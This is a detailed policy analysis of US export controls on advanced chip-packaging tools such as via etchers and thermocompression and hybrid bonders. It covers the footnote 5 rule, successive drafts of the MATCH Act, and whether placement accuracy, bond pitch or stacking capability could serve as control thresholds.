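In December 2024, BIS added "footnote 5" to the Entity List entries of certain companies because of their actual or potential role in making advanced chips for China. A US exporter generally needs a licence to send these companies anything under US jurisdiction, including a bonder. The footnote extends that jurisdiction to machines that foreign companies make abroad.

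The rule applies if a seller knows, or has reason to know, that a footnote 5 company is a party to the transaction or that the machine will go into equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders. The machine must also have a link to US technology. A single chip in the machine is enough if it was made with a US tool, or with a foreign tool derived from certain US technology. Almost any modern bonder contains chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that every chip meets this condition. It treats even one chip in a machine as a warning sign that the seller must resolve.

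Finally, the footnote 5 rule applies to a foreign-made machine only if the machine matches a listed entry, such as 3B991 (apart from its paragraphs on masks and mask blanks). Whether a thermocompression bonder makes "multiple bonds in a single operation" can therefore determine whether a sale from Asia needs a US licence.

Even then, the licence requirement depends on where the seller is headquartered and which country the machine ships from. BIS exempts most sales by companies from a list of countries that can control such equipment themselves, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea is not on that list, but it belongs to Country Group A:5, a wider group of US partners. Shipments from that group need a licence only for 3B993 machines that are not subject to equivalent local controls. The table shows how these rules apply to a 3B991 machine going to a footnote 5 company in China,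 assuming the seller's ultimate parent is in the same country as its headquarters.

| Seller's headquarters | Shipped from | US licence under the footnote 5 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Netherlands | No |
| Netherlands | Malaysia | No |
| South Korea | South Korea | No |
| South Korea | Malaysia | Yes |
| Singapore | Singapore | Yes |

On this reading, the rule would apply to a 3B991 bonder that ASMPT ships from its home country, Singapore, but not to one that Hanmi, the leading maker of thermocompression bonders for HBM, ships from South Korea, or to one from Besi of the Netherlands. The old entry therefore matters more than it did, but not for Hanmi and Besi, the two most important sellers for HBM and hybrid bonding.

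A seller that does need a licence has an advantage if an unrestricted foreign machine performs the same function, because BIS then reviews the application case by case unless the relevant Entity List entry specifies otherwise. ASMPT, for example, could cite a Korean bonder. The licence requirement also covers resale inside China. A Chinese dealer needs a licence to sell a used 3B991 bonder to a footnote 5 company if the machine meets the other conditions, although BIS would have difficulty enforcing this.

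Via etchers in 3B001.c fall under a separate rule for foreign-made machines. It covers all buyers in Macau or Country Group D:5, whether or not they are on the Entity List, but exempts most sellers in countries that BIS trusts to apply their own controls. For those sellers, Japanese or Dutch rules matter more.

### The end of the "front-end" qualifier

US rules also restrict help for Chinese toolmakers. A company needs a licence to send any US-jurisdiction item on the Commerce Control List to Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, if it knows the item is for developing or producing certain chip-making equipment there. 3B991 is one of the entries that define this equipment, so if it covers a bonder, the restriction can extend to listed parts for a Chinese factory that builds one.

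Until December 2024, a note limited this control to "front-end" production equipment. The front end of chipmaking is forming circuits on a wafer, and the back end is packaging and final testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the limit because it wanted to end questions about whether a toolmaker's product was front-end or back-end, and because it saw a risk that buyers would claim to be making back-end machines but use the parts for front-end machines listed in the same entry.

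Advanced packaging makes the distinction especially hard to apply. A via etcher works on whole wafers and uses much the same plasma technology as a transistor etcher, and hybrid bonding needs the kind of polishing and cleaning equipment that wafer factories use. When the industry has no clear dividing line, a definition in words can therefore be as open to dispute as a numerical threshold. BIS invited companies to identify entries that have no use in front-end production, which left room to narrow the control again.

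### Machines that no entry describes

The clearest gap is via filling. No semiconductor equipment entry describes the electroplating machine that fills a via with copper and also forms microbumps. Entry 3B991 covers many of the machines that prepare the via, including chemical vapour deposition equipment for insulating oxides and certain sputtering machines, which can deposit the metal seed layer. Paragraph 3B001.d.1 covers electroplating of cobalt, a metal for fine wiring inside chips, but does not mention copper. The nearest entry, 3B993.o.1, covers a different machine, vacuum annealing equipment that reflows copper to remove voids from wiring.

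The same entries also omit the ovens for mass reflow and the moulding machines that fill the gaps between dies. Hybrid bonders have no entry of their own, whether they place single dies or join whole wafers, and the general line on multiple bonds may not cover them. That line more plausibly covers thermocompression bonders, but it sets no parameter that would separate an HBM bonder from an ordinary one.

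A machine that no entry covers normally belongs to EAR99, the residual class. The footnote 5 rule does not apply to a foreign-made plating machine in this class, even if the buyer is a listed Chinese memory maker. The toolmaking control also does not cover parts for a Chinese copy of the machine, unless the parts are for other equipment that the control names.

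## What is the case for naming tools whatever their performance?

No US control entry describes the plating machine that fills through-silicon vias with copper, and the entry for via etchers applies only above three numerical limits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act, 2026), as its sponsors first drafted it, would cover both machines by name. The bill, which Representative Baumgartner of Washington introduced on 2 April, lists "through silicon via deposition and etch tools" and covers them "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Engineers class copper plating as a form of deposition, so "deposition" should include via filling as well as the layers that line the hole. The bill applies the same rule to etchers that work at very low temperatures, machines that deposit cobalt, and immersion scanners,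 which print circuit patterns through a film of water.

A company would need a licence to send these machines to a "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba) or service them there, and US officials would have a policy of refusing. Chip factories that foreign companies already own and run in those countries would be exempt. Allied countries that make such equipment, including Japan and the Netherlands, would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States would extend its jurisdiction to their exports, which the Dutch government opposes.

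### The comparability test

The four named types are only a minimum. The bill also covers any chip-making machine or component under US jurisdiction if officials determine that no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. Officials would have to review the list within 60 days of enactment and then every year. The test requires no threshold for any machine because it compares one maker's product with another's.

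The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, defines the comparison more closely. A Chinese tool is comparable if advanced chipmakers based outside the countries of concern would be indifferent between it and the market leader's tool, or would prefer it, given its cost, throughput, reliability and precision. Its makers must also produce enough to meet 75% of current demand from all countries of concern. Suppose factories in those countries want 400 hybrid bonders a year. Officials could control foreign bonders until those countries' own toolmakers could supply at least 300 comparable machines a year.

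The named types stay on the list even if they fail this test. The House bill lets officials release machines in entries 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 that do not meet the general definition, but not the named types. The difference could matter soon for via tools, because Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Under both April bills, comparability is also judged as of the date of enactment, so later Chinese progress would not release a tool.

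Another clause may make the names unnecessary. Both bills cover all chip-making equipment that already needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". North Korea is such a country, and US rules require a licence to send it almost anything except food and medicine. Read literally, the clause covers every chip-making machine under US jurisdiction, including bonders, so the bills would restrict them all for China too. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, because the named list and the comparability test would then add almost nothing. A court or agency would probably look for a narrower reading, but the wording leaves room for dispute about machines the bills do not name.

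### What survived in committee

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Baumgartner had prepared a replacement text for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Its Section 6, which defines the equipment, drops all four names and the phrase about performance. It refers instead to 3B001, 3B002 and the scanner paragraph 3B993.f.1 (without one of its conditions), as they stood on 1 January 2026.

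This restores the thresholds for via tools. The substitute covers a via etcher if the etcher meets the limits in 3B001.c.4 on etch rate, uniformity and aspect ratio, or falls under another paragraph of 3B001. It no longer names copper plating for vias, and no existing entry covers that process. It still covers cobalt deposition, but only where 3B001 describes it.

Immersion scanners fare differently. The condition that the substitute removes from 3B993.f.1 is the limit on overlay, so a scanner can no longer escape because it lines up its layers less exactly. The paragraph still requires a smallest feature of 45 nanometres or less, at a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more. Under the formula in the regulations, the smallest feature is a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how widely the lens gathers light:

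smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

In air, the numerical aperture can't exceed 1, so the formula gives at least 48 nanometres and no dry scanner meets the condition. Water raises the aperture to about 1.35, which gives 36 nanometres. The condition therefore covers the same machines as the name "immersion", because a physical barrier separates them from dry scanners. The limits for via etchers don't correspond to a physical barrier of this kind.

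In June, Baumgartner offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It keeps the same references to control entries but compares Chinese tools with those of "the United States and allied supplier countries" instead of the market leader's. The text does not specify which tool to use for the comparison when several allied companies sell tools of different quality. For example, a Chinese thermocompression bonder might match one from a small supplier but not one from Hanmi.

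| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names via deposition and etch tools | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adds "regardless of" performance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Control entries it cites | 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 (officials may release items) | 3B993 (officials may release items) | 3B001, 3B002, 3B993.f.1 without the overlay limit | Same as the substitute |
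| Includes tools that already need a licence | Yes | Yes | If the policy is to presume refusal | No |
| Volume a country of concern must reach | "High" | 75% of demand | "High" | "High" |
| First review after enactment | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Expires after | 5 years | No expiry | 5 years | 5 years |

Under all four versions, the review is repeated annually. The Senate bill omits the phrase about performance but still covers "all" tools for via deposition and etch, so the omission probably changes little. Once the substitute replaces the original House text, the House and Senate versions differ in substance on packaging equipment, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance.

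### The bill's place in the defence act

Congress has not enacted any of these versions. Supporters are now trying to pass the MATCH Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy law. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, eight days after a vote to take up the Senate's bill failed. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the Senate's version included the MATCH Act by late August.

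On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Negotiators had not released the text as of 4 December, but Bloomberg expected it within days.

The reported terms do not show which definition of equipment the package uses. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls, as in both April bills, whereas the substitute and the June amendment allow 240. But companies could service restricted tools in China with US permission, which is closer to the later House texts than to the April bills' policy of refusing it. The final text may therefore name tools for making vias, as the Senate bill does, or only cite control entries.

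### Clarity, design and upkeep

The bill's supporters have mostly argued for controls on whole countries, and have said little about whether to define tools by name or by technical threshold. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, objects that rules aimed at particular Chinese companies let Beijing buy through front companies. The Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* likewise promises to close "entity-specific loopholes". These arguments favour controls based on the machine instead of the buyer, which makes the machine's definition more important. Defining it by name has several advantages.

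A name is easy to apply when the machine has one well-known purpose. An exporter knows whether it sells an immersion scanner, and an official can usually tell from the catalogue. But to find out whether a via etcher falls under 3B001.c.4, an exporter must establish how much the depth of its holes varies across a wafer, and the entry gives no formula for the variation. Names may also help allies align their rules. If the United States and the Netherlands both control all immersion scanners, neither needs to ask whether the other has set the right overlay limit.

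If a control names a type of tool, a seller can't avoid it by making the machine slightly worse. Entry 3B001.c.4 covers an etcher only if it etches faster than 7 micrometres per minute. An etcher that runs at exactly 7 falls outside the entry and takes about 7 minutes 9 seconds to make a via 50 micrometres deep. One that runs at 7.1 takes about 7 minutes 3 seconds and falls within the entry if it meets the other conditions. A Chinese memory maker would lose six seconds per wafer with the slower machine. The original House bill would treat both machines the same, since both etch vias.

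Controls that name tools also need fewer technical updates. BIS has left its limit for die bonders at ±10 micrometres for at least 25 years, and ChinaTalk found in 2026 that the US government had not substantively updated its controls on chip-making equipment since December 2024. A threshold that nobody revises can stop matching the machines it was meant for, while "all immersion scanners" covers next year's models without a new rule. This advantage is weaker when the technique changes. For example, the drafters of the old entry for machines that make several bonds at once did not foresee hybrid bonding.

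The MATCH Act would still require technical work. Officials would have to compare Chinese and foreign tools every year, and under the Senate bill they would also have to estimate Chinese output and foreign chipmakers' preferences. That may be harder than revising an etch rate, though a mistake would affect only the tools added through the review, not the named ones.

### A deep etcher sold for sensors

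The case for naming depends on people agreeing on what the name covers. They may not agree on what counts as a via etcher, because the plasma process that makes vias also carves the moving parts of motion sensors and the cavities of tiny microphones. A microphone's cavity may even pass through the silicon, but it isn't a via because it carries no electrical connection. Toolmakers can sell very similar deep silicon etchers for all these products.

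Suppose that a company wants to sell such an etcher to a Chinese sensor factory. The House bill does not define a "through silicon via" tool, so at least three readings are open:

- The name covers any machine that can etch such vias. The sensor etcher is then a via tool, and so are most other deep silicon etchers.
- The name covers machines that their maker designed for vias. The sensor etcher is then outside the bill, and a seller could try to get around the name by changing the brochure and the recipes it supplies.
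- The name covers machines that the buyer will use for vias. The same etcher then falls in or out with each sale, and officials must rely on the buyer's word about later use.

The phrase "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics" does not settle which of these readings is correct. It makes a via tool's performance irrelevant but does not define which machines are via tools. The word "all" does not define this either.

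BIS's own entry, 3B001.c.4, has the same problem, because equipment must be "designed" to etch these vias before any of the entry's numbers apply. The table compares how that entry and the first two readings apply to four hypothetical etchers, each able to make vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

| Etcher | Etch rate (µm per minute) | Depth variation | 3B001.c.4 | Name, by design | Name, by ability |
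|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for memory vias | 10 | 1.5% | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Designed for memory vias, slower | 6 | 1.5% | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Designed for sensors | 10 | 1.5% | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Designed for sensors, less uniform | 6 | 3% | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

If officials judge a machine by what its maker designed it for, controlling the tool by name covers the slower memory etcher but leaves both sensor etchers uncontrolled, including one that would suit a memory factory. If they judge it by what it can do, the control covers that sensor etcher, but also the less uniform machine, which BIS has had little reason to restrict.

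By naming the tools, the House bill would cover more equipment than BIS chose to control, even among undisputed via tools. For example, it would cover an etcher that can only make shallow vias for older camera chips. BIS excludes such an etcher by setting a minimum aspect ratio. Plating machines are harder still to classify because they also form microbumps. A factory that plates only bumps for ordinary processors could find that the machine it needs counts as a "through silicon via" tool.

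BIS would have to settle these questions when it turned the law into regulations. The original House text would stop it from using an etch-rate limit to exempt sensor machines, but BIS could still describe how machines are built, as it already does for those that expose the ends of vias. Companies would have little chance to contest the result in court, because the House versions keep an existing exemption from most judicial review of export-control decisions. Even if Congress chose a simple name, exporters would still depend on a more detailed definition that BIS would write later.

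Supporters argue that a broad name would still allow some harmless sales. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the bill lets chip plants under US or allied control continue to do business in China. An existing foreign-owned sensor factory there could therefore still buy an etcher. The April bills limit this exemption to a "fabrication facility", which may not include a plant that only packages chips. The House substitute changes the term to "manufacturing facility", which fits packaging plants better. It also replaces the policy of refusal with a presumption of refusal, which would give officials more room to approve a sale to a Chinese sensor maker.

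A supporter could add that a broad control is safer, because a Chinese company can buy an etcher to make sensors and later use it to make memory. This argument is reasonable where the same machine can do both jobs. It is less persuasive if the company can buy a comparable Chinese etcher, since foreign toolmakers would then lose sales and the company could still make memory.

### Via tools but no bonders

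None of the four MATCH texts names a bonder, although every HBM stack requires bonding. Usable wording already exists in the US Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025 and restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies. The rule describes advanced packaging by technique, defining it as packaging that supports the 2.5D or 3D assembly of integrated circuits. Its examples include through-silicon vias, die or wafer bonding, and heterogeneous integration, which means combining different kinds of chip. The rule prohibits many investments in companies that develop or produce equipment for volume advanced packaging, and it sets no limit on accuracy or bond pitch.

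This wording covers makers of thermocompression or hybrid bonders. It would also cover a company whose wafer bonders only stack camera sensors, since that is also 3D assembly. This breadth is easier to accept in an investment rule, because an investor examines a company once and can ask what its products are for. An exporter would have to apply the same words to every model it ships, and a ban on all equipment for "die or wafer bonding" would cover many machines with no link to AI.

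Officials could still restrict bonders under the MATCH Act by adding them through the annual review, if no country of concern makes comparable ones in high volume. The House substitute directs reviewers to consider several components, including lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers, but does not mention bonders, so the agencies would have to decide on their own to consider them.

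The bill also restricts almost every item under US jurisdiction, including bonders, when the buyer is a listed chipmaker such as ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of DRAM. A supporter can therefore reply that CXMT could not legally buy a foreign HBM bonder even though no text names the machine. But the House substitute may not cover an independent packaging company that stacks memory for CXMT. It drops the original House bill's reference to plants "manufacturing at the direction of" a listed company, and a plant that only bonds finished dies may not count as a producer of advanced chips in its own right. For bonders, the substitute would thus rely largely on identifying the buyer, an approach that FDD Action criticises because front companies can defeat it.

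## Can accuracy, pitch, alignment or stacking capability pick out the tools that matter?

No version of the MATCH Act names a bonder, so a government that wanted to control bonders would still have to write the definition. If it defined them by a technical parameter instead of by tool name, the candidates would be accuracy, pitch, alignment and stacking capability.

| Candidate | What it measures | What it is a property of | Values today |
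|---|---|---|---|
| Placement accuracy | How far from its target a bonder may set a chip | Mainly the machine | About ±4 µm for ordinary chips, ±2 µm for HBM, 0.1 µm for hybrid bonding |
| Bond pitch | Distance between the centres of neighbouring connections | The product | Under 20 µm for the finest solder bumps, 10 µm and below for hybrid bonds |
| Alignment tolerance | How much misalignment a joint can bear | The product | Roughly a quarter of the pitch |
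| Stacking capability | How many layers a factory can stack | The machine, the materials and the factory together | 12 to 16 layers for HBM |

Placement accuracy is the most practical of the four parameters, because makers publish it in their data sheets. The other three depend at least partly on how the buyer uses the machine.

### How pitch sets the accuracy a bonder needs

A finer pitch needs a more accurate bonder, and the relation between them is geometric. In *YAP+*, Chen and Gupta (2025) model the share of hybrid-bonded chips that work, treating each copper pad as a disc that has to land on another disc. A misplaced pad can fail by overlapping its partner too little, which raises the electrical resistance, or by coming so close to the next pad that the insulator between them breaks down.

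Their standard example has a pitch of 1 µm, top pads 0.3 µm wide and bottom pads 0.5 µm wide. They require the pads to overlap by at least half the area of the top pad, and at least half of the designed gap between neighbouring pads to remain. Call the pitch p, the widths of the top and bottom pads d₁ and d₂, and the sideways error s. The designed gap is p − d₂. The error reduces it to p − s − d₁/2 − d₂/2. If half the designed gap must remain, then:

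s ≤ (p − d₁) ÷ 2

For the example, this gives 0.35 µm. The overlap condition has no such simple formula, but solving it numerically gives about 0.234 µm. This limit is stricter, so it is the largest error the joint can tolerate.

Both conditions scale with the pitch. If a designer keeps the same proportions, the permitted misalignment at other pitches is as follows:

| Pitch | Kind of joint | Permitted misalignment |
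|---|---|---|
| 20 µm | Solder bumps | 4.7 µm |
| 10 µm | Very fine solder or coarse hybrid bonds | 2.3 µm |
| 1 µm | Hybrid bonds | 0.23 µm |
| 0.2 µm | Experimental hybrid bonds | 0.047 µm |

*Imec and EVG push hybrid bonding to 200 nanometers* (Van Gerven, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that nearly matches this answer, which is that the error should be no more than a quarter of the pitch. The figure for solder is rougher than the others because the model describes copper pads. When a die floats on molten solder in an oven, surface tension pulls it towards its pads and corrects some of the error. A thermocompression bonder holds the die in place while the solder melts, so surface tension corrects less of the error.

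The permitted misalignment has to cover all errors, and the bonder's own error is only part of the total. Woychik and colleagues list thermal drift and warped dies among the other sources. A die that bulges towards the surface below stretches as it flattens, which moves its pads outwards, so some pads can miss even when the machine has centred the die within its specification. A die that curves the other way has the smallest alignment error but traps voids. Warping also affects the alignment of whole wafers. In Chen and Gupta's model, a bonded wafer that warps by 10 µm expands by 0.9 parts per million. At the edge of a 300 mm wafer, that is about 135 nm, more than half the permitted misalignment at a 1 µm pitch.

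An example shows how much the bonder's accuracy matters after allowing for these errors. Makers usually state accuracy "at 3 sigma", which means that about 99.7% of placements fall within the stated distance. Suppose that, at a 1 µm pitch, warping and heat shift the worst-placed pad on each die by 100 nm, which leaves 134 nm for the bonder's own error. A machine with an accuracy of 100 nm at 3 sigma would then keep more than 99.9% of dies within the limit, while one with 200 nm would keep 97.8%. At 97.8% per joint, only about 70% of stacks with 16 such joints would have every layer aligned.

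A less accurate bonder therefore raises the cost of a product long before it makes the product impossible. The buyer can accept the losses, widen the pitch or change the pads. In the example, making both pads 0.5 µm wide would reduce the tolerance from 0.234 to 0.20 µm, so some designers make the top pad smaller, although it then has less copper to carry current. These choices don't involve the bonder, and an exporter would rarely know about them.

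### What the data sheets show

A standard flip-chip bonder places chips face down on solder bumps, and its main advantage is speed. Besi's *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advX* lists an accuracy of ±4 µm, optionally ±3 µm, and a speed of up to 10,000 chips an hour. The related *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM hS* reaches 16,000 an hour at the same ±4 µm. Besi lists DRAM among the advX's uses, so the criterion "used for memory" would not distinguish it from an HBM bonder.

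Thermocompression bonders for HBM are about twice as accurate and a tenth as fast. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, a machine for stacked memory, offers ±2 µm accuracy and up to 1,000 dies an hour. DKSH's distributor page, *HANMI*, lists 1.5 µm as an option for a Hanmi bonder that stacks chips with through-silicon vias. ASMPT (2026) reports 2.0 µm for its FIREBIRD series, which it describes as proven for 16-layer HBM. The company has more than 500 thermocompression machines in mass production.

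For hybrid bonding, the figures drop by a factor of about 20. Besi's *Datacon 8800 CHAMEO ultra plus AC* gives 100 nm. The Investor reports that a competing machine from South Korea's Hanwha Semitech has a positioning error of 0.1 µm. Yu (2026) reports in *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* that SK hynix is evaluating the Hanwha machine on a production line.

Wafer bonders can be more accurate still. EV Group's *GEMINI FB BONDSCALE* describes two of them. The GEMINI FB aligns wafers to within 50 nm, and the company says such machines are used to make stacked image sensors, flash memory and DRAM. The BONDSCALE is for jobs such as transferring a thin layer of silicon from one wafer to another, where a lithography machine does the fine alignment afterwards. Its optical edge alignment is accurate only to 18 µm.

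Optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for fibre-optic cables, also need precise placement, because a small offset between a laser and the channel that receives its light wastes much of the light. ASMPT AMICRA's *AMICRA NANO* offers ±0.2 µm accuracy, and related models offer ±1.0 and ±1.5 µm. SEMI's *MRSI launches submicron die bonding solution for silicon photonics* (2020) describes a 0.5 µm bonder for high-volume production. Research laboratories also own machines this accurate. The University of Leeds' *Packaging and bonding* lists a semi-automatic bonder with 0.5 µm alignment accuracy.

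### Two trial thresholds

The table applies two accuracy limits to these machines. Both were invented for this comparison, and no government has proposed them. One covers bonders accurate to 2.5 µm or finer, a cutoff between the HBM bonders and the standard flip-chip bonders. The other covers bonders accurate to 0.5 µm or finer, a cutoff between solder and hybrid bonding. The comparison accepts the makers' accuracy figures as stated, although the makers may have tested under different conditions.

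| Machine | Main use | Stated accuracy | Covered at 2.5 µm? | Covered at 0.5 µm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besi FC QUANTUM advX | Ordinary flip-chip packages | ±4 µm (±3 µm option) | No | No |
| Besi TC advanced | Stacked memory | ±2 µm | Yes | No |
| ASMPT FIREBIRD | HBM and processors | 2.0 µm | Yes | No |
| Hanmi TC bonder | Stacks with through-silicon vias | 1.5 µm (option) | Yes | No |
| Besi CHAMEO ultra plus AC | Hybrid bonding of dies | 0.1 µm | Yes | Yes |
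| Hanwha SHB2 Nano | Hybrid bonding of dies | 0.1 µm | Yes | Yes |
| EV Group GEMINI FB | Image sensors, flash memory, DRAM | Under 0.05 µm | Yes | Yes |
| EV Group BONDSCALE | Layer transfer | 18 µm | No | No |
| AMICRA chip-on-substrate bonder | Optical modules | ±1.5 µm | Yes | No |
| AMICRA NANO | Optical modules | ±0.2 µm | Yes | Yes |
| MRSI-S-HVM | Optical modules | 0.5 µm | Yes | Yes |
| Leeds laboratory bonder | Research | 0.5 µm | Yes | Yes |

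The 0.5 µm limit covers the wrong tools today. It includes two optical bonders and a university's research machine, but none of the thermocompression bonders in the table, the kind used to stack today's HBM. It would also miss the next model, since Eitan, in *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, expects ASMPT's HBM bonders to improve only from under 2 µm to under 0.8 µm. The case for such a limit depends on memory makers' future move to hybrid bonding.

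A 2.5 µm accuracy limit covers all the HBM bonders and leaves out the standard flip-chip machines, but it also covers every optical bonder in the table. Changing the number can't fix this, because a limit covers every machine more accurate than it, and optical bonders are at least as accurate as HBM bonders. Controlling only a band, for example from 1.6 to 2.5 µm, would leave out the more accurate machines, but it would already miss the Hanmi option at 1.5 µm, and any maker could leave the band by making its product more accurate.

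The margin is also thin, since the optional ±3 µm accuracy of Besi's flip-chip bonder is only 1.5 times coarser than the ±2 µm of its HBM bonder. The HBM entry has a wider margin, because current HBM has at least about nine times the bandwidth density of graphics memory on an equal footprint. BIS's existing ±10 µm limit for die bonders avoids the thin margin only because, if its other conditions also apply, it covers every die bonder in the table, including ordinary ones.

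Whether it is a mistake to cover optical bonders depends on the purpose of the control. ASMPT's *AMICRA NANO* describes the machine as supporting hybrid bonding and as a tool for co-packaged optics, which puts optical and electronic parts in one housing for data centres. A government that wants to slow the building of AI data centres might want to cover it. But the machine can also assemble ordinary telecoms parts, and a control aimed at memory has no reason to include optical bonders.

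The opposite error occurs with the BONDSCALE, which falls outside both trial limits because its alignment is too coarse. EV Group recommends it for advanced memory and for backside power delivery, which supplies current from beneath the transistors in advanced processors. Another machine supplies the precision later, so the BONDSCALE's own accuracy is a poor guide to its importance.

### Why a limit on pitch or tolerance would miss HBM

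A control could instead cover bonders for products with a pitch of 10 µm or less. This limit would match a real change in technique, since Woychik and colleagues consider hybrid bonding necessary at about that pitch and below. But HBM still uses coarser microbumps, so the control would not cover the bonders used to make it. It would cover bonders for stacked image sensors, which already use hybrid bonds.

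No single pitch cleanly separates solder bonding from hybrid bonding, either. Eric Beyne of imec, a Belgian research centre, told EEJournal that solder pitch would probably stop shrinking somewhere between 10 and 5 µm. Eitan expects ASMPT's thermocompression process to work below 10 µm and to reach about 5 µm later. Both ASMPT and Besi sell hybrid bonders, but their papers may differ because ASMPT also has a large thermocompression business to protect. A limit of 10 µm could therefore soon cover some solder bonding, and a limit of 5 µm would leave the coarser half of hybrid bonding uncontrolled.

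Counting connections per square millimetre works worse, although it would look more like the HBM formula. On a square grid, a 10 µm pitch gives 10,000 connections per mm², the figure that ASMPT quotes as a minimum for its hybrid bonder's applications, and a 1 µm pitch gives a million. An HBM4 stack has somewhat more than 20,000 vias, but they are concentrated in part of the die, so the average over a footprint of 100 mm² is only about 200 per mm². One of the most advanced memory products on the market therefore scores low on this measure.

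Alignment tolerance has the same weakness as pitch, because it describes the product rather than the bonder. One bonder may build a joint that tolerates 5 µm of error and another that tolerates only 2 µm on the same day. Unlike pitch, alignment tolerance is also known only to the product's designer, who chooses the pad sizes and decides how much loss of contact is acceptable. An exporter would have to ask each customer for pad drawings.

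A joint can fail even when it is aligned within tolerance. EEJournal describes an imec trial that bonded dies to a wafer at a 2 µm pitch with errors below 350 nm, well within a quarter of the pitch. More than 85% of the connections worked in simple test structures. The figure was above 70% in chains of many connections, where one bad joint breaks the circuit. Something other than gross misplacement must have caused many of the failures.

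The best recent alignment results depend partly on steps outside the bonder. Imec (2026) and EV Group used a GEMINI FB to bond whole wafers at a 200 nm pitch, with an error below 40 nm on every die. The quarter-pitch rule would allow 50 nm. Imec attributes the new result partly to flatter polishing, a better pad design and lithography corrections made before bonding. EV Group (2018) already advertised an accuracy below 50 nm when it launched the aligner in that range of machines, and its brochure still gives the same figure, so a customs officer comparing the advertised figures would not see the improvement.

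### Stacking capability and the two HBM processes

A limit on stacking capability may not distinguish one bonder from another, though it sounds closest to what a government cares about. Such a limit might cover "bonders capable of stacking 12 or more layers of memory". Besi's data sheet for its thermocompression bonder includes a mode for stacked dies, with separate settings for each layer, but no maximum number of layers. There is no obvious mechanical reason for a maximum, since a bonder that can place a second die can place a twelfth if the stack below is flat enough and there is room under the head.

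The share of joints that work limits the height of the stack, and that share depends on the process. In the film method used by Samsung and Micron, the bonder does most of the work, finishing one layer before it starts the next. According to Eitan, this method controls warping and the gap between dies well and achieves pitches below 20 µm. It is slow and costly, and the film conducts heat poorly, which matters more as the stack gets taller.

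SK hynix's reflow-and-mould method splits the work among a bonder, an oven and a moulding machine. The moulding compound carries heat away better than the film, and Eitan considers the result strong enough for stacks of 12 to 16 layers. But the whole stack heats together in the oven and can warp, leaving uneven gaps.

Suppose both kinds of factory make a 12-layer stack. With the film method, a regulator could reasonably say that the bonder has the stacking capability. With SK hynix's method, a bonder that only places dies can't finish even a two-layer stack on its own, and neither can the oven or the moulding machine. The definition would cover either all three machines, including an oven with many ordinary uses, or none of them. A seller of such a bonder could truthfully say that the customer's oven makes the joints.

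Small errors also add up, and no single machine controls the total. If each of 16 gaps is 1 µm too wide, the stack is 16 µm too tall, about a third of the thickness of a memory die, and may exceed the 775 µm limit. Besi states that its bonder keeps the die parallel to the surface below to within 2 µm over 10 mm. Whether that is good enough depends on the solder, the film and the flatness of the die.

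With hybrid bonding, particle contamination may limit the number of layers more than the bonder does. Chen and Gupta assume one harmful particle for every 10 cm² of surface, and note that a particle 1 µm thick can leave a void hundreds of micrometres wide. At that density, a 1 cm² die would have no harmful particles about 90% of the time. If any particle ruined a joint, only 20% of stacks with 16 joints would work, even if the bonder placed every die perfectly. Real memory has spare connections that can save some of these stacks, and a good factory will be cleaner. Cutting the number of particles by a factor of ten would raise the share of working stacks to 85% with the same bonder.

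The height limit is set by a committee at JEDEC, which has already relaxed it. Some experts had expected HBM4 to need hybrid bonding, but JEDEC then raised the permitted height to 775 µm. Evertiq's *HANMI Semiconductor launches TC BONDER 4 for HBM4* (2025) reports that Hanmi expected to benefit directly. The new limit made thermocompression bonders suitable for a taller generation of memory without any change to the machines. SK hynix has since ordered more of them for HBM4, in a deal worth 44.2 billion won according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026). Hanmi's chairman argues that they will also serve for HBM5, TrendForce (2025) reports. Hanmi has a commercial interest in that forecast because it sells far more thermocompression bonders than anyone else, but the forecast fits SK hynix's plan to wait at least until HBM5 before adopting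 hybrid bonding.

ASMPT's own demonstration also suggests that 16 layers can be stacked without more accurate placement. Working with a large memory maker, the company built a 16-layer sample within 775 µm using a plasma treatment that strips oxide from the solder before bonding and leaves no residue for the moulding compound to trap. Eitan presents this treatment as the main advance and the improvement in placement accuracy to 0.8 µm as still to come.

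### Combining accuracy with force, heat and speed

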